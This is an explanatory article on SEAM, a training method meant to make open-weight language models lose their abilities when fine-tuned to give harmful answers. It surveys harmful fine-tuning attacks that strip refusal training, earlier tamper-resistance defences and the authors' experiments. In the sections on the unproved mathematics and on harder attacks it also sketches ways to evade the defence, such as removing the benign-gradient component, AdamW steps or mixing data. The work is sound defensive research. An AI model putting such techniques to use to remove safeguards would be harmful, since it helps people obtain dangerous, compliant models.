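# SEAM: language models trained to lose their abilities when fine-tuned for harm

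## Harmful fine-tuning and the idea of a self-destructing model

SEAM is a way of training a language model before its release so that the model loses its general ability if someone later trains it to give harmful answers. For everyone else, the model should work as usual. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), all of Stony Brook University, proposed the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* as a defence for models that anyone can download. They abbreviate "self-destructive language model" as SEAM.

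### Open weights and refusal training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and change it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) lists the benefits as customisation, privacy and open research. However, a developer who has published the weights can't watch for abuse or cut a user off, as a company can when it offers its model only through its own servers.

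Training a model means lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text it is supposed to produce. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of that step. With $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $L$ for the loss, one step is

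$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

Developers also use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb. They train the model on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Further training can remove this behaviour, and harmful fine-tuning does so with a dataset of harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

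That dataset can be very small. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. On the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, 10 examples and five training steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to about 80%. The developers of these models had used thousands or millions of examples to train them for safety. Harmless data also did damage, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

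Part of the reason seems to be that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B without refusal training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. So a model can appear safe after learning little more than an opening apology, and fine-tuning on harmful examples changes those opening tokens the most. In the same paper, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat (the share of harmful prompts that a judge model counts as answered harmfully) from 1.5% to 87.9%.

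Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, examined a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, during fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples. Refusal in such models depends on a few directions in their internal activations. During training, harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting does not explain the loss of safety well, since the updates specifically affect the structures behind refusal. This helps an attacker because the model stops refusing but keeps most of its competence.

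Newer models are also vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks, most of them kinds of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. They searched over 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. The worst attack on each model raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth. Hossain and colleagues also point out that filtering the fine-tuning data, mixing safety examples into it and repairing the model afterwards all require somebody in charge of the fine-tuning. With open weights nobody is in charge, so the protection has to be in the weights when the developer releases them.

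### Self-destructing models before SEAM

The phrase "self-destructing model" is older than the GPT-3.5 Turbo result. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was first posted in November 2022. It approached the problem from policy, where export controls, licences and access agreements are used to keep models from people who would misuse them. Such measures can fail, as when Meta's Llama leaked online despite its access agreement. Henderson and colleagues therefore assumed that attackers would get the weights sooner or later, and looked for a last layer of defence inside the model.

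They called the problem task blocking. The model should stay useful for desired tasks but give an attacker no head start on a chosen harmful task. They measured the head start as

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta)=\max_{f}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big),$$

where $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ ranges over the ways in which the attacker might fine-tune, $\mathcal{M}$ scores the outcome and $\theta^{r}$ is a network with random weights. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing from the published model and might as well start from scratch.

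Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that the loss on the harmful task is high after those steps, while the loss on the desired task stays low. Without the second condition, the network would unlearn everything. When the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model can reach a very high loss by giving the wrong answer every time, and an attacker who notices can swap the labels. MLAC counters this by applying the best linear adjustment to the simulated attacker's outputs before it computes the loss.

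Henderson and colleagues ran a small test with BERT-tiny, a miniature version of an early language model, and a dataset of professional biographies called "Bias in Bios". They wanted the model to keep recognising a person's profession from the biography but resist learning to recognise their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns even a random network learned to tell gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so pretraining gave hardly any advantage for MLAC to remove. After training the model with MLAC for 50,000 steps, they attacked it by searching over 50 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and frozen layers. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data. They also let the attacker choose settings using the full evaluation data, which a real attacker probably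 wouldn't have.

The blocked model did about as badly at gender identification as a random network, no matter how much data the attacker used. An older method that strips information from a model without simulating the attack made no visible difference after fine-tuning. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model could still learn the profession task, and it needed fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had trained on that task, so the comparison favours MLAC.

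This is decent evidence that starting weights can resist fine-tuning, at least for one pair of tasks in one tiny model. The defender had to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and the attackers did not try methods such as adapters, which include LoRA. "Self-destructing" is a strong word, because the blocked model fails to learn the harmful task but the definition does not require it to get worse at anything else.

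Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the approach to a large model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR, also simulates fine-tuning attacks, of 64 steps each, and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives them. When they maximised the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked model towards maximally uncertain predictions. Averaged over 26 attacks, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. However, the safeguard reduced accuracy on the remaining, harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack. The gain for refusals was modest, and protection against LoRA-type attacks was uneven. The 21 models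 that Hossain and colleagues later broke included one trained with TAR.

### The diagnosis and the threat model behind SEAM

Wang and colleagues think that the earlier defences share a flaw. These defences make an attack harder, for instance by raising the loss from which the attacker starts, but the attacker can still follow the harmful gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss on harmful data. An attacker with more data or a higher learning rate therefore still succeeds. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to the method of Henderson and colleagues, which looks for weights at a poor local optimum for the harmful task. Small training steps do not escape such an optimum, but larger ones may.

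The first version of their paper includes an experiment on this point. They took Llama-2-7b models with various defences, ranked the weights by how much each defence had changed them, froze the most-changed ones, and attacked the models with 1,000 harmful examples. Freezing made little difference to the attack. This result fits the diagnosis only indirectly, because it shows that an attack can succeed by changing the other weights but doesn't directly measure where the harmful gradient leads.

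Their remedy is to tie the two kinds of learning together, so that a training step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's competence on ordinary text. A ruined model counts as a success for the defender because the attacker presumably wants a model that complies *and* is still good at things. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark likewise counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its ability. Wang and colleagues illustrate the intended outcome with a request for bomb-making instructions. The ordinary model refuses. After harmful fine-tuning, it starts to explain, whereas the SEAM model produces fragments like "a thes in. I. and can".

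The threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker can do) is demanding. The attacker holds the weights, chooses the harmful data, the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps), and can fine-tune all the weights or use LoRA. Much earlier work assumed an attacker who only uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service. The defender acts only once, before release.

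This set-up still favours the defender in two ways. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has harmful examples similar to those the attacker will use, so it matters how well SEAM works when the two sets differ. They also consider only attacks that use fine-tuning. Someone who has the weights can also try to extract what the model already knows without training it, which attackers are likely to try first, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

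### Publication and name

Wang, Zhu and Wang posted the paper as a preprint in May 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The final version, *Self-Destructive Language Models*, with its title now in the plural, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026. It cites two other 2025 defences with related aims, CTRAP and SDD, and describes CTRAP as concurrent work. Their released code builds on the code of an earlier defence, representation noising.

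*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, uses the name "SEAM" for an unrelated method of removing backdoors from a classifier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, such as making a face-recognition system identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a privileged user. The defender first retrains the suspect model on clean data with random wrong labels, until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. Retraining on correct labels then restores the proper task but not the backdoor. In the SEAM of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker's own training triggers the forgetting, and the defender hopes it lasts.

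## How SEAM's training works and what its mathematics guarantees

SEAM trains the model towards weights at which the harmful gradient and the benign gradient (the gradient of the loss on ordinary, harmless text) point in opposite directions, so that fine-tuning for harm also damages the model's ordinary abilities.

### Three datasets and three loss terms

Wang and colleagues train with three sets of examples. The harmful set has 4,000 questions with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of question-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime and animal abuse. The benign set has 4,000 random examples from Alpaca. The refusal set pairs the same questions as the harmful set with refusals collected from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

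Each training step draws a small batch from each set and lowers the total

$$L(\theta)=L_{ul}(\theta)+\alpha L_{up}(\theta)+\beta L_{sd}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weight of the terms.

The self-destructive loss $L_{sd}$ is the new part. With $g_a$ for the harmful gradient (the "a" stands for adversarial) and $g_b$ for the benign gradient, it is their cosine similarity:

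$$L_{sd}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

$L_{sd}$ is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite, so lowering it pushes them toward opposite directions. It depends only on the two gradients at the current weights. Unlike MLAC and TAR, SEAM does not simulate an attack during training.

The unlearning loss $L_{ul}$ is the negative of the prediction loss on the harmful set, so lowering it makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. Wang and colleagues add it because a short attack might succeed before it has done much damage to the model's abilities. If the prediction loss on the harmful set starts higher, the attacker needs more steps, and each step should reduce those abilities further.

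The details come from *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and a final component turns the last layer's output into predictions of the next token. Rosati and colleagues apply that component to the output of every layer, which gives one prediction loss per layer, and raise all of these losses. They also take the logarithm of the result, because a loss that training raises can grow very large and outweigh the other terms. The gradient of $\log \ell$ is $\nabla\ell/\ell$, so at a loss of 10 the gradient is a tenth of what it would be without the logarithm.

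Raising the harmful loss is weak protection by itself. Rosati and colleagues tried this without the layers on Llama-2-7b-chat. After an attack with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate they tested, the model's average harmfulness was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. With 10,000 examples, both reached 0.74.

The utility preservation loss $L_{up}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the refusal set, and it is the only term that directly rewards the model for producing good text. This is unusual. Rosati and colleagues, for example, include the prediction loss on harmless data to protect general ability. SEAM uses the benign set only through the direction of its gradient, and the cosine can be -1 whether the benign loss is high or low.

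Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Some models refuse poorly to begin with, and training on refusals corrects that. Refusals also preserved ability better than benign examples did. They attribute this to the contrast with $L_{ul}$, since both terms act on the same harmful prompts and this stabilizes the model's internal representation of them. Without $L_{up}$, the model scored close to chance before any attack. $L_{ul}$ may also help preserve general ability once the gradients are opposite, because a step that raises the harmful loss then lowers the benign loss.

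The default settings are $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, with 500 steps in batches of 8. That amounts to one pass over 4,000 examples.

### How strongly the gradients must oppose each other

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the harmful gradient is $(3,4)$ and that the attacker takes a step of size 0.01. The weights change by $-(0.03,\,0.04)$. For a small step, the change in any loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so the harmful loss changes by

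$$-(3\times 0.03+4\times 0.04)=-0.25.$$

If the benign gradient is $(4,3)$, the cosine is $24/25=0.96$. The benign loss changes by $-(4\times 0.03+3\times 0.04)=-0.24$, so the attack improves the model on ordinary text too. SEAM aims for the opposite case, where the benign gradient is $(-4,-3)$, the cosine is $-0.96$, and the same step raises the benign loss by 0.24.

However, an attacker who also has ordinary text, which is easy to get, can compute the benign gradient and remove the part of each step that lies along it. In the example, this leaves the direction $(-0.84,\,1.12)$. A step of size 0.01 against that direction lowers the harmful loss by 0.0196, about 8% of the original 0.25, and has no first-order effect on the benign loss.

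In general, if $c$ is the cosine and $\bar g_b$ is the benign gradient scaled to length 1, the remaining direction is $g_a-c\|g_a\|\bar g_b$. The harmful loss falls by $\eta(1-c^2)\|g_a\|^2$ instead of $\eta\|g_a\|^2$, so the attacker makes $1-c^2$ times as much progress.

| Cosine | Progress kept without raising the benign loss | Steps needed for the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times as many |
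| -0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times as many |
| -0.96 | 8% | 13 times as many |
| -0.99 | 2% | 50 times as many |
| -1 | 0% | no such step exists |

These figures assume small steps, a constant learning rate and a constant cosine. Even so, they show that a negative cosine is a fairly weak condition. At -0.5 the attacker loses only a quarter of the progress, and the reduction becomes serious only close to -1. Wang and colleagues report that the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart in two-dimensional plots. This establishes that they oppose each other in the plotted plane, but the size of the angle matters a great deal, because even 120 degrees gives a cosine of only -0.5.

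### Training on a gradient of gradients

To lower $L_{sd}$ by ordinary training, the developer needs its gradient. Because $L_{sd}$ is computed from gradients, this requires differentiating twice. The second derivatives of a loss form a square table called the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one weight changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table has 49 billion billion entries, which would take up roughly 100 million terabytes at two bytes each.

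Fortunately, the calculation never needs the whole table. Appendix B of Wang and colleagues' paper differentiates the cosine and arrives at

$$\nabla L_{sd}=\frac{H_a\delta_a}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{H_b\delta_b}{\|g_b\|},\qquad \delta_a=\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_a,\qquad \delta_b=\bar g_a-c\,\bar g_b,$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses and a bar marks a gradient scaled to length 1. The vector $\delta_a$ is the part of the benign direction at right angles to the harmful gradient. Only that part matters, because making a gradient longer or shorter leaves the cosine unchanged. Each Hessian appears only as a product with a single vector, and such a product has a simple meaning: $H_a\delta_a$ is the rate at which the harmful gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $\delta_a$.

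That rate is easy to estimate. Move the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $\delta_a$, compute the harmful gradient again, subtract the old one and divide by $\epsilon$:

$$H_a\delta_a\approx\frac{g_a(\theta+\epsilon\delta_a)-g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The same procedure gives $H_b\delta_b$, and putting both into the formula for $\nabla L_{sd}$ gives the estimate that SEAM uses:

$$\widehat{\nabla L_{sd}}=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_b(\theta+\epsilon\delta_b)-g_b(\theta)}{\|g_b\|}+\frac{g_a(\theta+\epsilon\delta_a)-g_a(\theta)}{\|g_a\|}\right).$$

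The pseudocode in Wang and colleagues' paper pairs these quantities differently from the formula. It computes the harmful batch's gradient at weights shifted along $\delta_b$ and the benign batch's gradient at weights shifted along $\delta_a$. A literal implementation would not compute the gradient of the cosine. The formula and the derivation agree, so the pseudocode probably contains a misprint.

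The estimate requires four gradients per training step, two on harmful data and two on benign data, on top of the two for $L_{ul}$ and $L_{up}$. Computing six gradients instead of two should take about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues found that SEAM took 3.1 times as long as a version without $L_{sd}$.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu had already used a similar approximation in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), but to keep gradients small during training. *OFMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected data, explains that automatic differentiation can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector exactly without building the Hessian, using about as much computation as one more gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they write that direct optimisation requires the Hessian.

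Estimating by differences can still be more practical. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) compared the two methods on image classifiers. In a preliminary test, accuracy was almost the same, at 94.20% with differences and 94.34% with exact products computed by automatic differentiation. For one of the paper's main experiments, training took about 3 hours and 14 minutes with differences and 8 hours and 40 minutes with automatic differentiation.

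### The error bound

The one theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper concerns the accuracy of this estimate:

$$\left\|\widehat{\nabla L_{sd}}-\nabla L_{sd}\right\|\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{L^H_a}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{L^H_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)+O(\epsilon^2).$$

The constants $L^H_a$ and $L^H_b$ limit how fast the two Hessians change as the weights move. If a Hessian did not change, the difference of gradients would be exact. The faster it changes, the larger the estimate's error over a distance $\epsilon$. The last term represents errors that shrink at least as fast as $\epsilon^2$.

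The proof assumes that the model's output varies continuously and that its gradients and Hessians change at a limited rate. Wang and colleagues assume the limit on the Hessians only near the current weights, since it would be unrealistic for a neural network as a whole. These assumptions are ordinary in this kind of analysis, and the result is a standard error estimate for a difference formula.

An intermediate step of the proof gives a tighter bound, in which the main error terms are multiplied by $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine. That factor is about 0.08 at a cosine of -0.96, so the error should shrink as training approaches its goal. The true gradient of $L_{sd}$ also shrinks as the cosine nears -1, in proportion to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This could slow the last stretch of training, which provides most of the protection.

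The bound also gets worse when either gradient is small, because the lengths $\|g_a\|$ and $\|g_b\|$ are in the denominators. This is a slight problem for SEAM, because a model that is good at ordinary text is near a low point of its benign loss, where the average benign gradient is small.

According to the theorem, a smaller $\epsilon$ is always better, but the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and a computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits. A shift of total length $\epsilon=0.001$, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, moves each of them by about $10^{-8}$. A 32-bit number near 0.01 is precise enough to record that change, but with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ the shift per weight is about $10^{-11}$, and rounding removes it. A smaller $\epsilon$ also magnifies rounding errors in the gradients, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides the difference by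 $\epsilon$.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training with $L_{sd}$ alone. Values of $10^{-6}$, and of $10^{-2}$ or more, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the self-destruction. They chose $10^{-3}$. This number could not have come from the theorem alone, because it depends on the constants $L^H_a$ and $L^H_b$, whose values the paper does not give.

### What remains unproved

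The theorem shows that each update in the defender's training closely follows the gradient of $L_{sd}$ if $\epsilon$ is suitable. It doesn't cover attacks, and it doesn't show that training brings the cosine near -1 or that a model with a cosine near -1 will collapse under attack. On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues write that attacks which restore harmfulness "inevitably move against benign gradient". The mathematics supports only a small part of this much stronger claim.

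The part it does support is a single small step. Suppose that the cosine is negative and that the benign gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance the weights move. After one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the harmful loss, the benign loss rises by at least

$$\eta\,|c|\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|-\tfrac{1}{2}M\eta^2\|g_a\|^2.$$

This is positive when $\eta$ is below $2|c|\,\|g_b\|/(M\|g_a\|)$, so the benign loss is certain to rise if the step is small enough. This limit shrinks as the benign gradient shrinks. Above it, the benign loss may still rise, perhaps by a lot, but the formula doesn't guarantee this and only an experiment can establish it.

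An attack also takes many steps, and opposite gradients at the start do not determine where it ends. Suppose the harmful loss is half the squared distance from $p=(-3,-4)$, and the benign loss is half the squared distance from $q=(-4,-3)$. At $(0,0)$ the gradients are $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the case in the earlier example that helps the attacker. The cosine between the gradients is exactly -1 only on the line segment between $p$ and $q$, so training on $L_{sd}$ would move the weights there. At the midpoint both losses are 0.25.

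Attacks from the midpoint and from $(0,0)$ both end at $p$, where the benign loss is 1. The loss rises to 1 in the first attack and falls from 12.5 to 1 in the second. The trap worked as designed at every step but did not change the final model. Real networks have many low points instead of one, and the starting weights influence which one an attacker reaches. SEAM may therefore lead attackers to a much worse low point than they would otherwise reach, but we can't establish this from the cosine at the start.

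Attackers may also step in directions other than that of the harmful gradient. AdamW, the optimiser in Wang and colleagues' default attack, rescales the change to each weight separately, and its first step moves all weights by about the same amount. Suppose the harmful gradient is $(1,5)$ and the benign gradient is $(4,-1)$, with a cosine of about -0.05. A plain gradient descent step on the harmful loss, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the benign loss by 0.01. A first AdamW step at the same learning rate moves both weights down by 0.01, which lowers the benign loss by 0.03 and the harmful loss by 0.06. An attacker who freezes the second weight and trains only the first also lowers both losses.

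Neither trick works at a cosine of exactly -1, because each component of one gradient then has the opposite sign to the matching component of the other. Near -1, a large model has no such guarantee, because a few large components can dominate the cosine, while AdamW gives the billions of small components nearly as much weight as the large ones.

The choice of data also matters. The harmful gradient in $L_{sd}$ is an average over many kinds of harm, and it can oppose the benign gradient even if the gradients of some individual examples do not. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues more broadly that when a defence restricts particular gradient directions, an attacker can always find other directions, at right angles to the restricted ones, that still lower the harmful loss. This argument does not transfer directly to SEAM, which constrains the relation between two whole gradients, but the $1-c^2$ calculation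 leads to a similar result whenever the cosine is above -1.

Finally, training imposes the opposition between the two gradients only at the weights it passes through. After release, the attacker's fine-tuning moves the model to other weights, where both gradients are different. If gradients change at a limited rate, the opposition must persist for some distance around the released weights, but nobody has calculated that distance for a real model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call SEAM's design a "coupling trap" and note that nothing enforces the coupling once the weights are public. Because the mathematical guarantee is only local, experiments are needed to determine whether the trap extends far enough.

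## The authors' experiments on attacked models

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SEAM stops nearly all the fine-tuning attacks they tried. Under attack, a SEAM model usually either keeps refusing or loses the ability to write sentences. The few exceptions involve newer models, or kinds of harm that SEAM's training data did not include.

### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Wang and colleagues train it with SEAM's default data and settings. Their standard attack then fine-tunes all the weights on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. They strengthen the attack by raising the learning rate in five settings from 0.00002 to 0.0002.

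The attack examples are new ones from BeaverTails, so they resemble the defender's data, as the threat model assumes.

The authors give each attacked model two scores, and an attacker wants both to be high. The harmfulness score (HS), from 0 to 100, is the average rating that a classifier trained on BeaverTails gives the model's answers to harmful prompts. The zero-shot score (ZS) is the model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-easy and HellaSwag. Guessing gives a ZS of about 25.

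### The cost before any attack

On Llama-2-7b, SEAM costs very little. ZS falls from 51.6 to 50.8, and HS is 5.0 with or without SEAM.

The defence would be useless if ordinary fine-tuning also set it off, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of the model on harmless tasks and compared their scores:

| Harmless task | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
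| Topics of news articles (AG News) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| MMLU, mathematics and logic | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| MMLU, medicine | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| MMLU, law and politics | 52.8 | 53.5 |

The differences are small, and some are gains while others are losses. The two largest losses are both in mathematics, but at about 1.5 points each they could easily be due to chance.

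The SEAM model refused fewer harmless requests than the undefended model, even though training on thousands of refusals might have made it refuse more. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the SEAM model refused 16% of the safe prompts and the undefended model 24%. Both refused all the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune both models on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts with helpful answers. Wrong refusals dropped to 8% for SEAM and 14% for the undefended model. The SEAM model still refused 98% of the unsafe prompts, while the undefended model now refused only 90%.

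SEAM lowers ZS more on some other models. ZS fell by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-3b, 2.6 on Qwen2.5-7b, 3.8 on Llama-3.2-3b and 6.3 on Llama-3.1-8b, from 61.5 to 55.2. The drop on Llama-3.1-8b is about a sixth of the model's margin over guessing, which is a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. These models also became better at refusing. Before any attack, their HS was between 26 and 38 without SEAM and between 6 and 7 with it.

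### Resistance to weak attacks and collapse under strong ones

Wang and colleagues repeated the standard attack on Llama-2-7b 20 times with different random seeds. The averages are:

| Learning rate | Undefended HS | Undefended ZS | SEAM HS | SEAM ZS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5e-5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8e-5 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1e-4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
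| 2e-4 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model becomes very harmful and keeps almost all of its ability, while the SEAM model never becomes harmful. The SEAM model's results vary little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 for HS and 1.4 for ZS.

The SEAM model resists the attack at learning rates up to 8e-5. Its ability declines, but it still writes normal refusals. For example, after an attack at 5e-5, Wang and colleagues asked both models which poisons are best for assassinations. The undefended model named several, and the SEAM model refused in full sentences and suggested seeking help.

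At 1e-4 and above, the SEAM model's ZS is no better than guessing, and its answers consist of punctuation and short common words in no order. Its answer to a question about cracking a game begins "a a to can and to. to in to the" and continues like this to the end.

The classifier behind part of the evidence tends to react to words such as "yes" and "sure", so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the answers contained harmful content. GPT-4o scored the attacked undefended model between 44.7 and 77.0 and SEAM between 0 and 2.0, so the result does not depend on the choice of judge.

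Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on models with six earlier defences, including TAR and representation noising. These defences resisted the attacks at a learning rate of 2e-5. At 8e-5 and above, the harmfulness score (HS) rose sharply for most of them, while the zero-shot score (ZS) hardly changed. SEAM had the lowest HS throughout, but Wang and colleagues trained the competing models themselves, and defences often do better when their inventors apply them.

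The authors ran six further attacks on Llama-2-7b with 10,000 harmful examples, using different optimisers and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. None produced a model that was both harmful and capable. With LoRA, however, the SEAM model didn't collapse. HS stayed between 5.1 and 8.6 and ZS between 43.6 and 48.6, even when LoRA covered many more parts of the network. Protection against LoRA in these tests therefore came entirely from resistance. The highest learning rate the authors tried with LoRA was 1e-4.

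Wang and colleagues' conference poster summarises the results as "No-Win For Attackers", which is accurate for the settings in the table. But an attacker can choose any learning rate, and the SEAM model's HS rises slowly from 2.6 to 5.5 before the collapse. ZS falls from 39.3 to 25.8 between learning rates of 8e-5 and 1e-4, and the experiments do not show how high HS gets between those two rates.

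### Which parts of SEAM do the work

Wang and colleagues also removed each loss term in turn. Without the self-destructive loss $L_{sd}$, attacks hardly reduced ZS, so this term seems to cause the collapse. Without the unlearning loss $L_{ul}$, attacks still reduced ZS, but by less than with the full method, which fits the unlearning loss's intended role of prolonging the attack.

The results for different values of $\beta$, the weight of $L_{sd}$, are more informative. At a hundredth of the default weight, an attack at 1e-4 succeeds, with an HS of 67.5 and a ZS of 47.3. At a tenth of the default, the same attack makes the model collapse. An attack at 5e-5 fails even at a hundredth of the default, with an HS of 3.3. This suggests that resistance and collapse have different causes. Unlearning and refusal training seem to be enough to resist weak attacks, and the opposed gradients seem to matter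 when the attack is strong. Raising $\beta$ too far lowers ZS even before any attack, to 46.1 at 100 times the default.

The weight of the refusal term, $\alpha$, matters much less. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5, and ZS before an attack stayed between 48.3 and 50.9. The choice of harmless dataset isn't critical either. When they replaced Alpaca with MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the model still resisted weak attacks and collapsed under strong ones, although HS reached 9.4 at a learning rate of 5e-5.

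Wang and colleagues tested whether the gradients oppose each other by computing them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless batches. They then plotted the gradients in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The two groups overlap in the undefended model and lie on opposite sides in the SEAM model. However, Wang and colleagues plotted the second and third components, leaving out the first because harmful and harmless gradients differ along it in every model, including the undefended one. Each plot also covers only one small part of the network. The plots therefore fit the intended mechanism but don't give the cosine for the whole model.

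SEAM's training time is reasonable compared with that of other defences, and the developer only has to do this training once. The paper lists a time of 135.7 for SEAM, compared with 126.2 for TAR, 161.9 for representation noising and 63.8 for Vaccine, a defence that makes the model's internal representations harder for an attack to shift. The table gives no unit, so only the ratios between these times are meaningful.

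### Harder attacks

An attacker who knows about SEAM would try to avoid setting off the collapse. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Llama-2-7b.

In one test, Wang and colleagues hid harmful examples among harmless ones. With 20% harmful data, HS reached 76.6 for the undefended model and 9.5 for SEAM. The SEAM model's ZS was 50.8, almost exactly what it was before the attack. They describe "graceful utility degradation" as the harmful share grows, but they measured no real degradation. The model did not lose its abilities, and only its resistance to harmful fine-tuning kept HS low. SEAM's HS rose with the share of harmful data, from 4.0 with none to 9.5 at 20%, and they did not test larger shares.

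Another attack penalised the loss of ability by including performance on ordinary text in the training objective. With the largest penalty, the SEAM model ended with an HS of 9.4 and a ZS of 44.6, compared with 3.1 and 42.7 without the penalty. The undefended model's HS was 65.7. Wang and colleagues did not test a stronger related attack, which removes from every training step the part that harms performance on ordinary text. Oddly, SEAM's HS at the three middle settings (5.5, 5.5 and 9.1) is the same as in the test with mixed data, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

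Patience did not help the attacker either. The next table gives HS and then ZS for long attacks at very low learning rates:

| Learning rate | 2,500 steps | 12,500 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 6.3 / 45.5 | 9.9 / 39.2 | 0.0 / 25.7 |
| 5e-6 | 9.7 / 40.5 | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 25.0 |

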